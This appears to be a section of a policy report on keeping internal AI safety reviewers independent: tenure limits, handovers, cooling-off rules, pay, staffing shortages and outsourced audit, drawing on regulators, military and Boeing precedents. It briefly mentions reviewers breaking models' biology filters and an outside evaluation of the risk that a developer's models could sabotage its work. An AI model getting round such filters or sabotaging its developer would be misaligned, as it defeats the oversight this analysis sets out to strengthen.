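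The first members of a new review team will probably arrive together. The company can give them limits of one, two, three and four years so that they don't all leave at once, and give every replacement the full four. Seconded engineers suit the one-year and two-year places because they would leave at about that time anyway.

Resignations will disturb the schedule. If one reviewer in five resigns each year, only 41% (0.8⁴) will remain after four years, and their end dates may bunch together. The company could require at least six months between any two end dates and shorten a term, rather than lengthen it, when a replacement would break this rule.

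The outgoing and incoming reviewers should overlap. NRC rules for fuel-cycle plants set a goal of about three months, and a regional administrator must approve an overlap longer than six months. Paying two people for three months adds about 6% to the staffing cost of a four-year post. The same overlap would add 25% if the limit were one year, the length of a term on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

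Much of the handover will concern findings that are still open. GAO estimated that banks resolved 72% of the concerns that the Federal Reserve raised between January 2018 and May 2023 within two years, and another 15% within three. AI engineers may fix most flaws faster than banks do, but a reviewer who leaves on schedule will still pass some on. Her successor needs a list of open findings with the original evidence and every promised date that the engineers missed. The files should also include earlier drafts and the reason for dropping any finding.

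During a handover, the outgoing reviewer can pass on opinions shaped by friendships as well as knowledge. If the outgoing reviewer says that the filter's lead engineer is trustworthy and that a certain alarm is always false, the newcomer may start with assumptions her predecessor formed over four years. She should examine a few closed findings and reach her own conclusions before discussing the team with her predecessor.

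A company with only five or six reviewers may have nobody to rotate. It could reasonably borrow from the exemption for small audit firms and let an expert stay beyond four years if an outside evaluator repeats one of her reviews at least every three years, and more often if the models are changing quickly. It could also copy the NRC's week at another site by having her review a different team once a year.

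### Counting years, releases or reviews

In a company that reorganises its safety teams as often as OpenAI has, reviewers may never reach a four-year limit if it applies to a named team and restarts after each reorganisation.

When a unit is reorganized, a reviewer's time with it should keep counting toward the limit if the lead is the same person or if at least half of the engineers they reviewed are in the new unit. For example, a reviewer may have spent three years with a safeguards team when the company merges it with another group and renames it, keeping the lead and most of the engineers. If the limit were tied to the unit's name, she could spend four more years with them, or seven in total.

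Sometimes the reorganisation breaks up the team instead. If the lead has left and most of the engineers are new, the reviewer has few friends left on the team. She may also be the only person who remembers why the filter has its present threshold, and moving her then would lose knowledge the company cannot replace. An extra year could be justified, though someone else should judge her earlier approvals because she may still be reluctant to criticise them. Frequent reorganisation is therefore a poor argument in itself for a shorter limit, and the pace of the work is a better one.

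Bank examiners work in annual cycles, so an examiner-in-charge who serves five years sees about five. If a developer releases a model every 35 days, as Anthropic did on average in the summer of 2026, a reviewer with a four-year limit would see about 42 releases. Each could bring a tense week in which engineers want an answer and she has to decide how strongly to object. A company could set the limit in releases or reviews instead of years.

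| Limit | With a release every 35 days | With a release every six months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 42 releases | 8 releases | Ignores how often the reviewer has to judge the unit |
| Ten releases | About 12 months | 5 years | The company decides what counts as a release |
| Six full reviews, two a year | 3 years | 3 years | Informal advice and small checks do not count |

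A limit based on the number of releases fails most easily. Managers could split one update into three to remove a strict reviewer sooner, or combine several updates to keep a lenient one longer. The count would also stop during a pause in releases, even though reviewers and engineers might work together more closely than usual then.

A company can limit the number of consecutive reviews a person leads. According to GAO, the FDIC bars the examiner in charge of a small bank from leading more than two consecutive examinations there. A limit on reviews fits the evidence from factories better than a limit in years, since Short and colleagues and Ball and colleagues both studied what happens when the same person comes back. But a reviewer can also grow close to a team through daily messages and meetings outside formal reviews, so the company still needs a limit in years.

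A limit on years and a limit on consecutive reviews can apply to different parts of the job. A reviewer could stay with a unit for up to four years but lead no more than three consecutive full reviews of it. With two full reviews a year, she would hand over the lead after 18 months and continue as a tester or adviser. The unit would then regularly have a new lead reviewer with authority over the conclusion, who could consult an experienced colleague. After four years, the reviewer would stay away from the unit for at least two years before reviewing it again. The company would need a separate ban on taking a job in the unit to address any hopes she had of joining it.

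Internal audit should record these limits by person as well as by post, listing the engineers and leads whose work each reviewer has judged, the dates, and the reviews she led. Switching from filter testing to access controls within the same unit would then not count as a move, though the OCC let its team leads count such a switch. Only the board committee should be able to grant an extension, in writing and for no more than six months, unless a reorganisation has replaced both the lead and most of the engineers.

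## Protecting people who return to the teams they reviewed

A career auditor who reaches her tenure limit moves to another unit and remains an auditor, but a seconded engineer goes back to building models. The engineer's secondment agreement guarantees her a job in her home team. Many organisations also impose a cooling-off period, during which someone who has reviewed a unit may not take a job in it. If the engineer has reviewed her home team, the company cannot both return her to it when the secondment ends and enforce the cooling-off period.

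Few engineers would volunteer to spend a year or more as reviewers without knowing where they would work afterwards. But a reviewer who can join the unit she is judging may treat it gently in the hope of a good job there. To limit this kind of risk, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A 2004 law bars senior federal bank examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave their agency. Neither law had to address guaranteed returns, because these auditors and examiners had not been promised jobs at the organisations they judged.

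AI developers already move staff from reviewing to building. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024 and reportedly reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 and became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Without a published rule on such moves, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new job is a reward for lenient reviews, though nothing suggests that either man reviewed his future colleagues leniently.

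### Four ways to resolve the conflict

Suppose an engineer from the team that built a biology filter joins internal audit for 18 months. The company could bar her from reviewing the filter team, send her to a different team afterwards, make her wait before she returns, or keep her as an auditor.

| Answer | How it resolves the conflict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| She never reviews her home team | She never judges the people she will rejoin | Someone else must review the team she knows best |
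| She returns to a different team | She can review her home team without going back to it | She loses her old post and must not review the team she will join |
| She returns after a delay | The people she reviewed cannot reward or punish her straight away | Her engineering knowledge goes out of date |
| She stays in auditing | She no longer depends on the engineers she reviewed | People who want to keep building models will not volunteer |

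The best general rule is already in her secondment agreement, which says that she never reviews her home team. The rule is less restrictive than it seems, because the look-back period would keep her from reviewing her own work for most of the posting anyway.

Sending an engineer to a different team after her posting mostly changes which leads she has a reason to please. If she knows in advance that she will join the cybersecurity safeguards team, she has a reason to please its lead, so the company must keep her out of reviews of that team instead. If the company doesn't decide until the posting ends, she has a reason to please every lead who might have a vacancy. A move suits an engineer who wanted to change teams anyway.

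A 12-month delay would weaken the link between a lenient review and a job. But during those months, the company would have to find her useful work that involved neither building nor reviewing safeguards.

Staying in auditing is a good outcome for an engineer who finds she prefers it, but requiring it would turn a secondment into a change of career. Requiring it only of engineers whose findings had made them unpopular would be even worse, because their colleagues would see it as a punishment for strict reviewing.

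Even if a reviewer never reviews her home team, she still needs a cooling-off period, because she might hope for a better job in one of the teams she does review. The company should bar her from joining any such team for 12 months after her last review of it. In a company with 12 engineering teams, an engineer who reviewed five of them in her final year could still work in seven, including her own. In a company with four, she might have reviewed all the others and have only her home team left, so a guaranteed post there matters most at a small company.

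A reorganisation can bring back a reviewer's conflict of interest. Suppose she reviews the cybersecurity team in March, and the company merges it with her home team in May. If she returns in August, she will be working with people she judged five months earlier. She should be able to choose between an equivalent post in another team and waiting on full pay until the following March. If an executive made the choice for her, the executive could use a merger to keep a strict reviewer from returning.

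### Does the hope of a later job make reviewers lenient?

Cooling-off periods are based on the assumption that reviewers go easy on possible employers. Two studies of people who changed jobs suggest that whether reviewers do so depends on what the new employer wants from them.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), studied analysts at credit rating agencies who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's rating with other agencies' ratings of the same company, since a high rating might only mean that the company was healthy. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. The study found no sign that they did the same for other companies they covered, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation. Still, an analyst who honestly thinks highly of one company may both rate it well and want to work there.

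*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who hope for private jobs enforce the law more aggressively, because winning hard cases advertises their skill. But lawyers who went to firms that defend clients against the regulator showed signs of leniency, as did those based in Washington.

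A company that hires the credit analyst who rated it has already benefited from the analyst's high rating. A law firm that hires a litigator usually was not the defendant in that litigator's cases, and may want the toughest one it can find. An AI company contains both kinds of employer. The lead of a safeguards team benefits if a reviewer passes the team's filter, while the lead of another team may want to hire the engineer who broke it. A cooling-off period stops reviewers from taking jobs with the team they reviewed but still lets them join other teams. The company can give reviewers more reason to be thorough by showing their best attacks to engineers on other teams once the flaws are fixed.

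The comparison is weaker for a guaranteed return, because neither study covered people who already had a job waiting. Someone with a guarantee doesn't have to earn the post but may still want to be welcome in it. Even if the engineer has criticised only safeguards teams other than her own, an executive who runs both those teams and hers may have a say in her next promotion.

### Promotion targets in the US military

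The American armed forces had a similar problem with officers who took joint posts, which are in organisations that deal with matters affecting several services. An officer in a joint post might have to put another service's needs first while her own service still controlled much of her career. Before 1986, the services assigned their most talented officers to key posts of their own, according to testimony from GAO (2003).

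The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made joint duty a condition of promotion to general or admiral, unless the Secretary of Defense granted a waiver. According to GAO's *Joint Officer Management*, a full joint tour originally lasted three and a half years, or at least two for officers in combat operations. Ambitious officers now had to leave their service for a time, and the services had to release their best people if they wanted them to reach the top ranks.

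The act also set targets for promotion rates. Under the current version in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, officers who are serving or have served on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, should be promoted at least as often as comparable officers at their own service's headquarters. Majors and more senior officers with a formal joint qualification should be promoted at least as often as all comparable officers in their service.

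The law requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the officers sent to joint posts are good enough to win promotion at these rates. It does not tell promotion boards to favour them. A service that sent only people it could spare would probably miss the targets. But meeting a target does not prove that joint duty left officers' careers unharmed. If a service sends excellent officers and then promotes them at the average rate, it meets the target for joint-qualified officers, even though their time away may have held them back. The comparison with headquarters staff is more demanding if the services choose those staff carefully too.

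Congress has relaxed the monitoring over the years. At first the Secretary had to report promotion rates at least every six months and notify Congress immediately of any failure to meet the promotion targets. Congress made the reports annual in 1996. In 2008 it also narrowed one target from everyone who had served in a joint post to officers with the joint qualification. In 2014 it abolished the reports but kept the targets.

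The Defense Department was slow to accept the rules. GAO (1988) noted that the department had proposed redefining the promotion targets and shortening the minimum tours, and that Congress had not agreed. The same review found that Air Force officers who served two joint tours mid-career could not fit in both the tours and their education without losing time from their normal assignments.

In 2002, GAO credited the Department of Defense with progress on educating, assigning and promoting joint officers, but found that it relied on waivers to comply. GAO's *A Strategic Approach Is Needed to Improve Joint Officer Development* (2003) reports that the department left 311 of its 808 critical joint posts without joint specialists in fiscal year 2001, the highest number up to then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*, many experts still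 regard the act as a success. These findings cover who filled the posts and how their careers went, but not whether officers became more willing to contradict their own service.

Copying the targets would be safer for an AI company than copying the requirement to serve. An engineer who joins internal audit only because she needs it for promotion may do the minimum and avoid making enemies. The company would do better to count a posting as equal to leading an engineering project of the same length, and to send the board committee a yearly comparison of promotion rates.

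A small company can learn little from that comparison. Suppose 30% of comparable engineers are promoted in a given period, and none of five returning reviewers is. Even with no prejudice, this would happen about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If only two of 20 returning reviewers were promoted, the result would be harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce a result that low less than 4% of the time. A company with a handful of returning reviewers should have someone independent examine each case.

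### Separate appraisals and fixed tours

Promotion boards use officers' appraisals when deciding whom to promote, according to a GAO review of how the military services evaluate officers. Whoever writes an appraisal can therefore affect the officer's career long after the posting ends.

The US Army Trial Defense Service provides lawyers for soldiers facing courts-martial. These lawyers often work at the same base as the commander responsible for the case and the senior Army lawyer who advises that commander. If either of them wrote the defence lawyer's appraisal, she might hesitate to challenge the prosecution. The Army therefore has more senior defence lawyers assess her, in a separate rating chain led by the head of the Trial Defense Service. Military law also forbids anyone to give her a lower rating because she defended an accused person zealously.

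A defence lawyer who is rated through a separate chain may later work for someone whose prosecutions she fought, and that person may still remember it. But the appraisal in her file comes from people who wanted her to defend her clients well. The effect of separate rating on trials is hard to measure, because a timid defence and a bold one can end in the same verdict.

Many of the Army's inspectors general, who inspect units and investigate complaints, are in a position closer to a seconded engineer's. They are regular officers who normally serve a three-year tour and then return to other duties. A local commander can't unilaterally reassign an inspector whose findings are unwelcome, because ending a tour early requires approval from the Inspector General of the Army.

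However, a local inspector general works for the commander, who also rates the inspector's performance. That makes sense when the inspector examines the commander's subordinates, but it leaves the inspector poorly placed to investigate the commander. The Army therefore sends allegations against generals to investigators at a higher level. If the head of safety at an AI company rates the reviewers, the company needs another route for findings about the head of safety.

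### Boeing's delegated engineers

Reviewers can have formal authority while the company they check controls their careers, as happened at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who dealt with it directly. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed these engineers. They acted for the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing managers assessed their performance and influenced their pay.

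Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee described several occasions when delegated engineers failed to give the FAA important safety information.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was certifying the MAX. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure caused any particular mistake in the certification. But engineers who are afraid to report pressure are unlikely to tell the regulator about it, so the FAA would have struggled to discover the problem by waiting for complaints.

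Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each new delegated engineer a manufacturer selects, and it assigns safety advisers to stay in contact with these engineers. The act also bars supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with delegated engineers' work, including by threatening or harassing them or giving them duties that conflict with their safety role.

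These changes gave the regulator more control over who did the work, but the engineers remained Boeing employees. In 2021 the FAA surveyed a small sample of them, and about a third still described problems such as pressure or difficulty being open with the regulator.

The act also required an independent panel of experts to examine the system. The panel reported in February 2024, five years after the second crash. By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to choose employees for furlough, which Boeing had not fully separated from the business.

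The comparison supports separate appraisals for seconded AI reviewers, but reviewers also need some protection after they return to their teams, when internal audit no longer manages them. A safeguards lead who can't write the engineer's appraisal during the secondment may still rank her for layoffs a year later.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Part of Korbak's job was to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The case shows how hard it can be to protect staff who work with reviewers, especially when the company says the dispute concerns confidential information.

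OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In the full statement, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

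Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators and their safety advocacy. According to posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

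Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher helping METR with the investigation. Security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

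A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed secrets from it before sharing it. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to the press. All three researchers said they had never shared such information with anyone outside the company.

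Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it has not released, and a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That argument is strongest if the researchers shared only what their jobs required, which is disputed.

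OpenAI could have given the researchers more information without revealing its secrets or making the personnel matter public. The three say they never received a written explanation of which information they were accused of mishandling. Without one, they had no specific accusation to answer, and their colleagues could not learn which conversations were safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, although he has an obvious interest in the dispute.

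*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted its chief executive to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

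A written rule on contact with evaluators would help both sides. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, as the Journal describes it, employees are told to share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. An employee can check a planned conversation against a list like this.

OpenAI took a more restrictive approach in November, when it announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. In many cases OpenAI can choose which employees the assessors speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those employees at least know they have permission to talk. But if OpenAI has approved only a few people, it may easily guess who made a critical remark, and an employee with bad news may not be among those approved.

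Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo, one of the assessors, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This condition may stop an evaluator from publishing an employee's mistaken remark, but it doesn't protect the employee who made it.

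### Terms that protect a returning reviewer

A secondment agreement should cover the two years after the engineer returns as well as the posting itself. Two years normally includes two rounds of pay and promotion decisions, which gives her some protection against a manager who waits before retaliating. The main terms could be as follows:

| Subject | During the posting | For two years after she returns |
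|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | The chief audit executive writes it. Managers whose teams she has reviewed may correct facts but may not rate her. | Her new manager writes it, and a manager from another department checks it against her work. |
| Equity | Her existing shares vest on their original schedule. New grants follow a fixed scale for her grade. | An independent pay committee must approve any grant below the normal range for her grade. |
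| Promotion | She remains eligible, and the posting counts as much as leading an engineering project of the same length. | A panel from outside the departments she reviewed decides. |
| Return | The company reserves a post at her old grade or higher, with similar work. | Her department may not move her to a lesser job or choose her for layoff without the board committee's consent. |
| Appeal | She can take any complaint of retaliation to the board committee. | The same right continues, including after a dismissal. |

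The chief audit executive should judge the engineer on the quality of her tests and reasoning, whatever she concludes. If her appraisal depended on how many flaws she found, she might exaggerate minor ones. She should get as much credit for a thorough test that reveals no serious flaws in a filter as for one that breaks it.

Equity is harder to make neutral, because a reviewer probably owned shares before she took the role. If she holds $1 million in shares and a successful launch raises the company's value by 5%, she gains $50,000. Taking the shares away would deter almost everyone from volunteering. The company can at least make sure that no manager can change her grants in response to a finding. Her shares would still give her a conflict of interest, which is another reason for a career auditor to write the overall conclusion and for an outside evaluator to repeat some of the tests.

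A guaranteed return must cover the work as well as the title. A lead who resents a returning engineer could give her the promised grade and salary but leave her to maintain an old logging tool while everyone else works on the next model. The agreement should describe the kind of project she will join. Someone outside her department should speak to her after three months and again after a year, because she may not want to file a formal complaint about dull assignments.

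Colleagues may object that these terms protect weak engineers. Most of them change who makes a decision but not the standard, so the panel can still refuse to promote her and her manager can still criticise poor work. The restriction on layoffs is a privilege, however, and the company should end it after two years.

An appeal needs a standard of proof, since executives rarely admit to retaliation. American law on financial whistleblowers has a useful one. An employee must show that her protected report contributed to the employer's action against her, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that the employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent. A company could apply this standard to any reviewer who loses a job, a promotion or part of her pay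 after an unwelcome finding.

Before dismissing a reviewer, the company should give her the reasons in writing, including the rule she allegedly broke, the conduct and the date. She should have at least ten working days to reply, and an investigator who reports to the board committee should examine the evidence. If the company suspects a leak, it can suspend her access to confidential systems immediately while continuing to pay her. She should keep her unvested shares until the committee decides, because otherwise she could win her appeal and still lose much of her pay.

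## Filling the posts when experts are scarce

Good terms may persuade an engineer to spend 18 months as a reviewer, but few people have the necessary skills, and many employers want those who do. A company that can't fill its posts will be tempted to relax its rules on who may review what, so a shortage threatens the reviewers' independence as well as the quality of their reviews.

### How many people could do the work

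Nobody keeps a register of AI safety experts, so any count of them is an estimate. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical areas such as policy and advocacy. The technical group had grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 730 by late 2026. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and published research, then made an intuitive guess.

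The estimate is probably too low. McAleese estimated 30 people for Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another inferred from McAleese's earlier upward revisions that the true total could be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that a change of method explained some of the revisions. Doubling the estimate would still give only about 1,200 people.

In a second estimate, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles in early 2026 for a Bloomberg column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts, but probably missed staff with no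 public sign of their safety work.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called Glass.ai's estimates of their safety staff too low and declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that it embedded safety in all its key teams. If so, the company has more safety experts than Glass.ai found, but many of them help build the systems a reviewer would have to judge.

The developers have also grown much faster than the safety field. Anthropic went from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Tetley (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026. Many of the new employees presumably do not work on models, but those who do produce far more than before. The average Anthropic engineer contributed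 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Code volume is a poor measure of risk, but reviewers have much more code to check.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by the spring of that year the company was creating training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Anthropic does not say whether those reviewers were overworked, but the freeze shows that a company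 short of reviewers can slow the work until they catch up.

The supply of beginners is growing quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains early-career safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. These recruits have never built any of the company's models, so they would not be reviewing their own work. But they need experienced supervisors and would find it hard to tell a senior researcher that his test was badly designed, so they are better suited to running tests than to leading reviews.

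### Competition for the same people

Reviewers need many of the same skills as engineers, so a company has to pay them similar salaries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers, a senior grade, ranged from $350,000 to $850,000 in late 2026, not counting shares. The company had more than 600 vacancies and told investors that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense. Less pay data is public for safety reviewers and internal auditors. A developer that paid its auditors on a bank's scale would probably attract people who understand audits but few who could break an AI model's biology filter.

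Outside organisations want safety experts too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for the end of 2026 or early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). If the six companies that signed the White House accord each wanted 24 internal reviewers, they would need 144 in total, about a fifth of the estimated 730 technical safety experts.

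Several safety staff have left the leading developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, both resigned in February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October and criticised the industry's safety culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. These cases do not show that safety staff leave more often than other employees. But a new recruit would take a long time to learn what Robinson knew about how OpenAI had reached its published conclusions on many models.

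A shortage of experts makes conflict-of-interest rules harder to enforce. For example, a company might have only five people who understand its biology filter well enough to review it, four of whom built it. If the fifth leaves for an outside evaluator a month before launch, the company can delay the launch, pay an outsider to do the review, or let one of the builders do it. The last option is the quickest, and after the company has made a few such exceptions, people may start to treat them as normal.

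Developers and evaluators hire from each other, which can also weaken an outside check. An evaluator testing a developer's filter may have worked with its lead engineer, or may hope to work for the developer next year. A developer should therefore ask outside specialists for the same list of past work and relationships that it requests from its own reviewers.

Scarcity also gives reviewers some power. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies sometimes respond to criticism because they fear their staff will conclude that they are behaving badly, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A reviewer who could easily find another job also has less reason to fear her manager. This protection is strongest for well-known experts, and it can be weaker for employees who have to give up shares when they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher,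 gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026 and warn publicly about its work, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

### Shares, cash and pay set by the board

Shares give employees throughout a company a financial interest in its launches. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each. If the total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is $17 million or less. If the share price fell by 5%, an employee with $17 million in shares would lose $850,000, as much as the highest base salary for a staff software engineer.

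Most employees probably own much less than the average, because at least four in five joined after 2024. Early employees could buy shares very cheaply. IBTimes UK reports that employees could exercise their options at an average price of $2.89 a share, while Anthropic's prospectus assumed a listing price of $74. The people who have known the company's systems longest therefore tend to have the most to lose from a delay.

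Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that such large stakes could influence how staff approach safety decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not give in to business pressure. Anthropic also tries to screen applicants by asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to The Free Press Journal. But applicants can easily guess the preferred answer and give it whether or not they mean it. Changing how the company pays reviewers would be more reliable.

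| Form of pay | Advantage for independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of new shares | A successful launch does not increase the reviewer's new pay | She still has a stake through any shares she already owns |
| Shares she receives or can sell only years later | She has a reason to care about failures that appear long after a launch | She may lose them by resigning, and the share price may not reflect harm to people outside the company |
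| Pay set by a board committee | Managers who want to launch cannot reward or punish her | Directors may own shares themselves, and she may try to please them |

A large developer can afford to pay its reviewers in cash. If it would normally give each of 12 reviewers $500,000 a year in new shares, paying them cash instead would cost $6 million a year. That is slightly less than Anthropic's revenue per employee over 12 months, which was $6.6 million. A start-up that pays in shares because it is short of cash would find this much harder.

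Deferred shares can weaken a reviewer's independence. A reviewer who will receive most of her shares in three years has a reason to prevent a scandal, but also a reason to keep her job when managers ignore her findings. In June 2026, options that employees could not yet exercise made up about half the value of Anthropic's outstanding options. If a company defers a reviewer's pay, she should keep it when she leaves, unless the company proves misconduct.

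Board control protects reviewers from their managers, but it can lead them to try to please the board instead. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, it did not make auditors more objective. The committee should therefore set a pay scale in advance instead of deciding each reviewer's reward after reading her reports.

Career reviewers should receive cash on this scale and no new shares. Seconded engineers should keep the share terms in their secondment agreement, because otherwise they would return to engineering poorer than their colleagues. Requiring them to sell all their shares before the posting may be impossible. Anthropic, for example, let most employees sell only 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and a further 35% after its annual results. At a listed company, seconded engineers should sell on dates fixed before the posting starts, because they may learn of a delayed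 launch before investors do.

### In-house, jointly staffed or outsourced audit

A company can employ fewer experts by using outsiders for some or all of its internal audit. Gomez and colleagues compare a team of employees, an employee-run team with help from outside specialists, and a team from an outside provider. The table summarises their ratings, in which a low risk is best.

| Risk | Employees only | Joint staffing | Outside provider |
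|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or doubtful independence | Medium, because outsiders may distrust a company that checks itself | Low, because outsiders take part in the most important audits | Low, unless the provider has commercial conflicts of interest |
| Lack of expertise | Medium, because employees know AI but may not know auditing | Low | Medium, because the provider knows auditing but not the company's systems |
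| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| High cost or inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. The chief plans the audits and checks that problems are fixed, while the specialists supply knowledge the company lacks. Only employees, or even just the chief, need to see the most sensitive material. The researchers based their ratings of the three arrangements on their own judgement, because they had no record of AI developers using them.

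Joint staffing makes good use of scarce experts when each company needs them for only part of the year. If six developers each need an expert on biological weapons for eight weeks, one person could serve them all in 48 weeks, whereas separate teams would need six. But that person would learn confidential details about six rivals and would tend to overlook the same dangers in all six reviews. The companies should therefore change experts from time to time, even when the current one is excellent.

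The arrangement also gives the chief audit executive a lot of power. A chief who has grown close to management could ask outside specialists easy questions, or stop hiring those who give unwelcome answers. The board committee should therefore hold the specialists' contracts and choose at least one of the outside tests each year. A specialist who disagrees with the chief's summary should be able to send the original findings to the committee.

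Restricting access to secrets protects confidential information, but it also makes the reviewer depend on the company under review to answer accurately. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. For a filter against dangerous pathogens, an internal auditor with full access should check a sample of the answers against the original logs.

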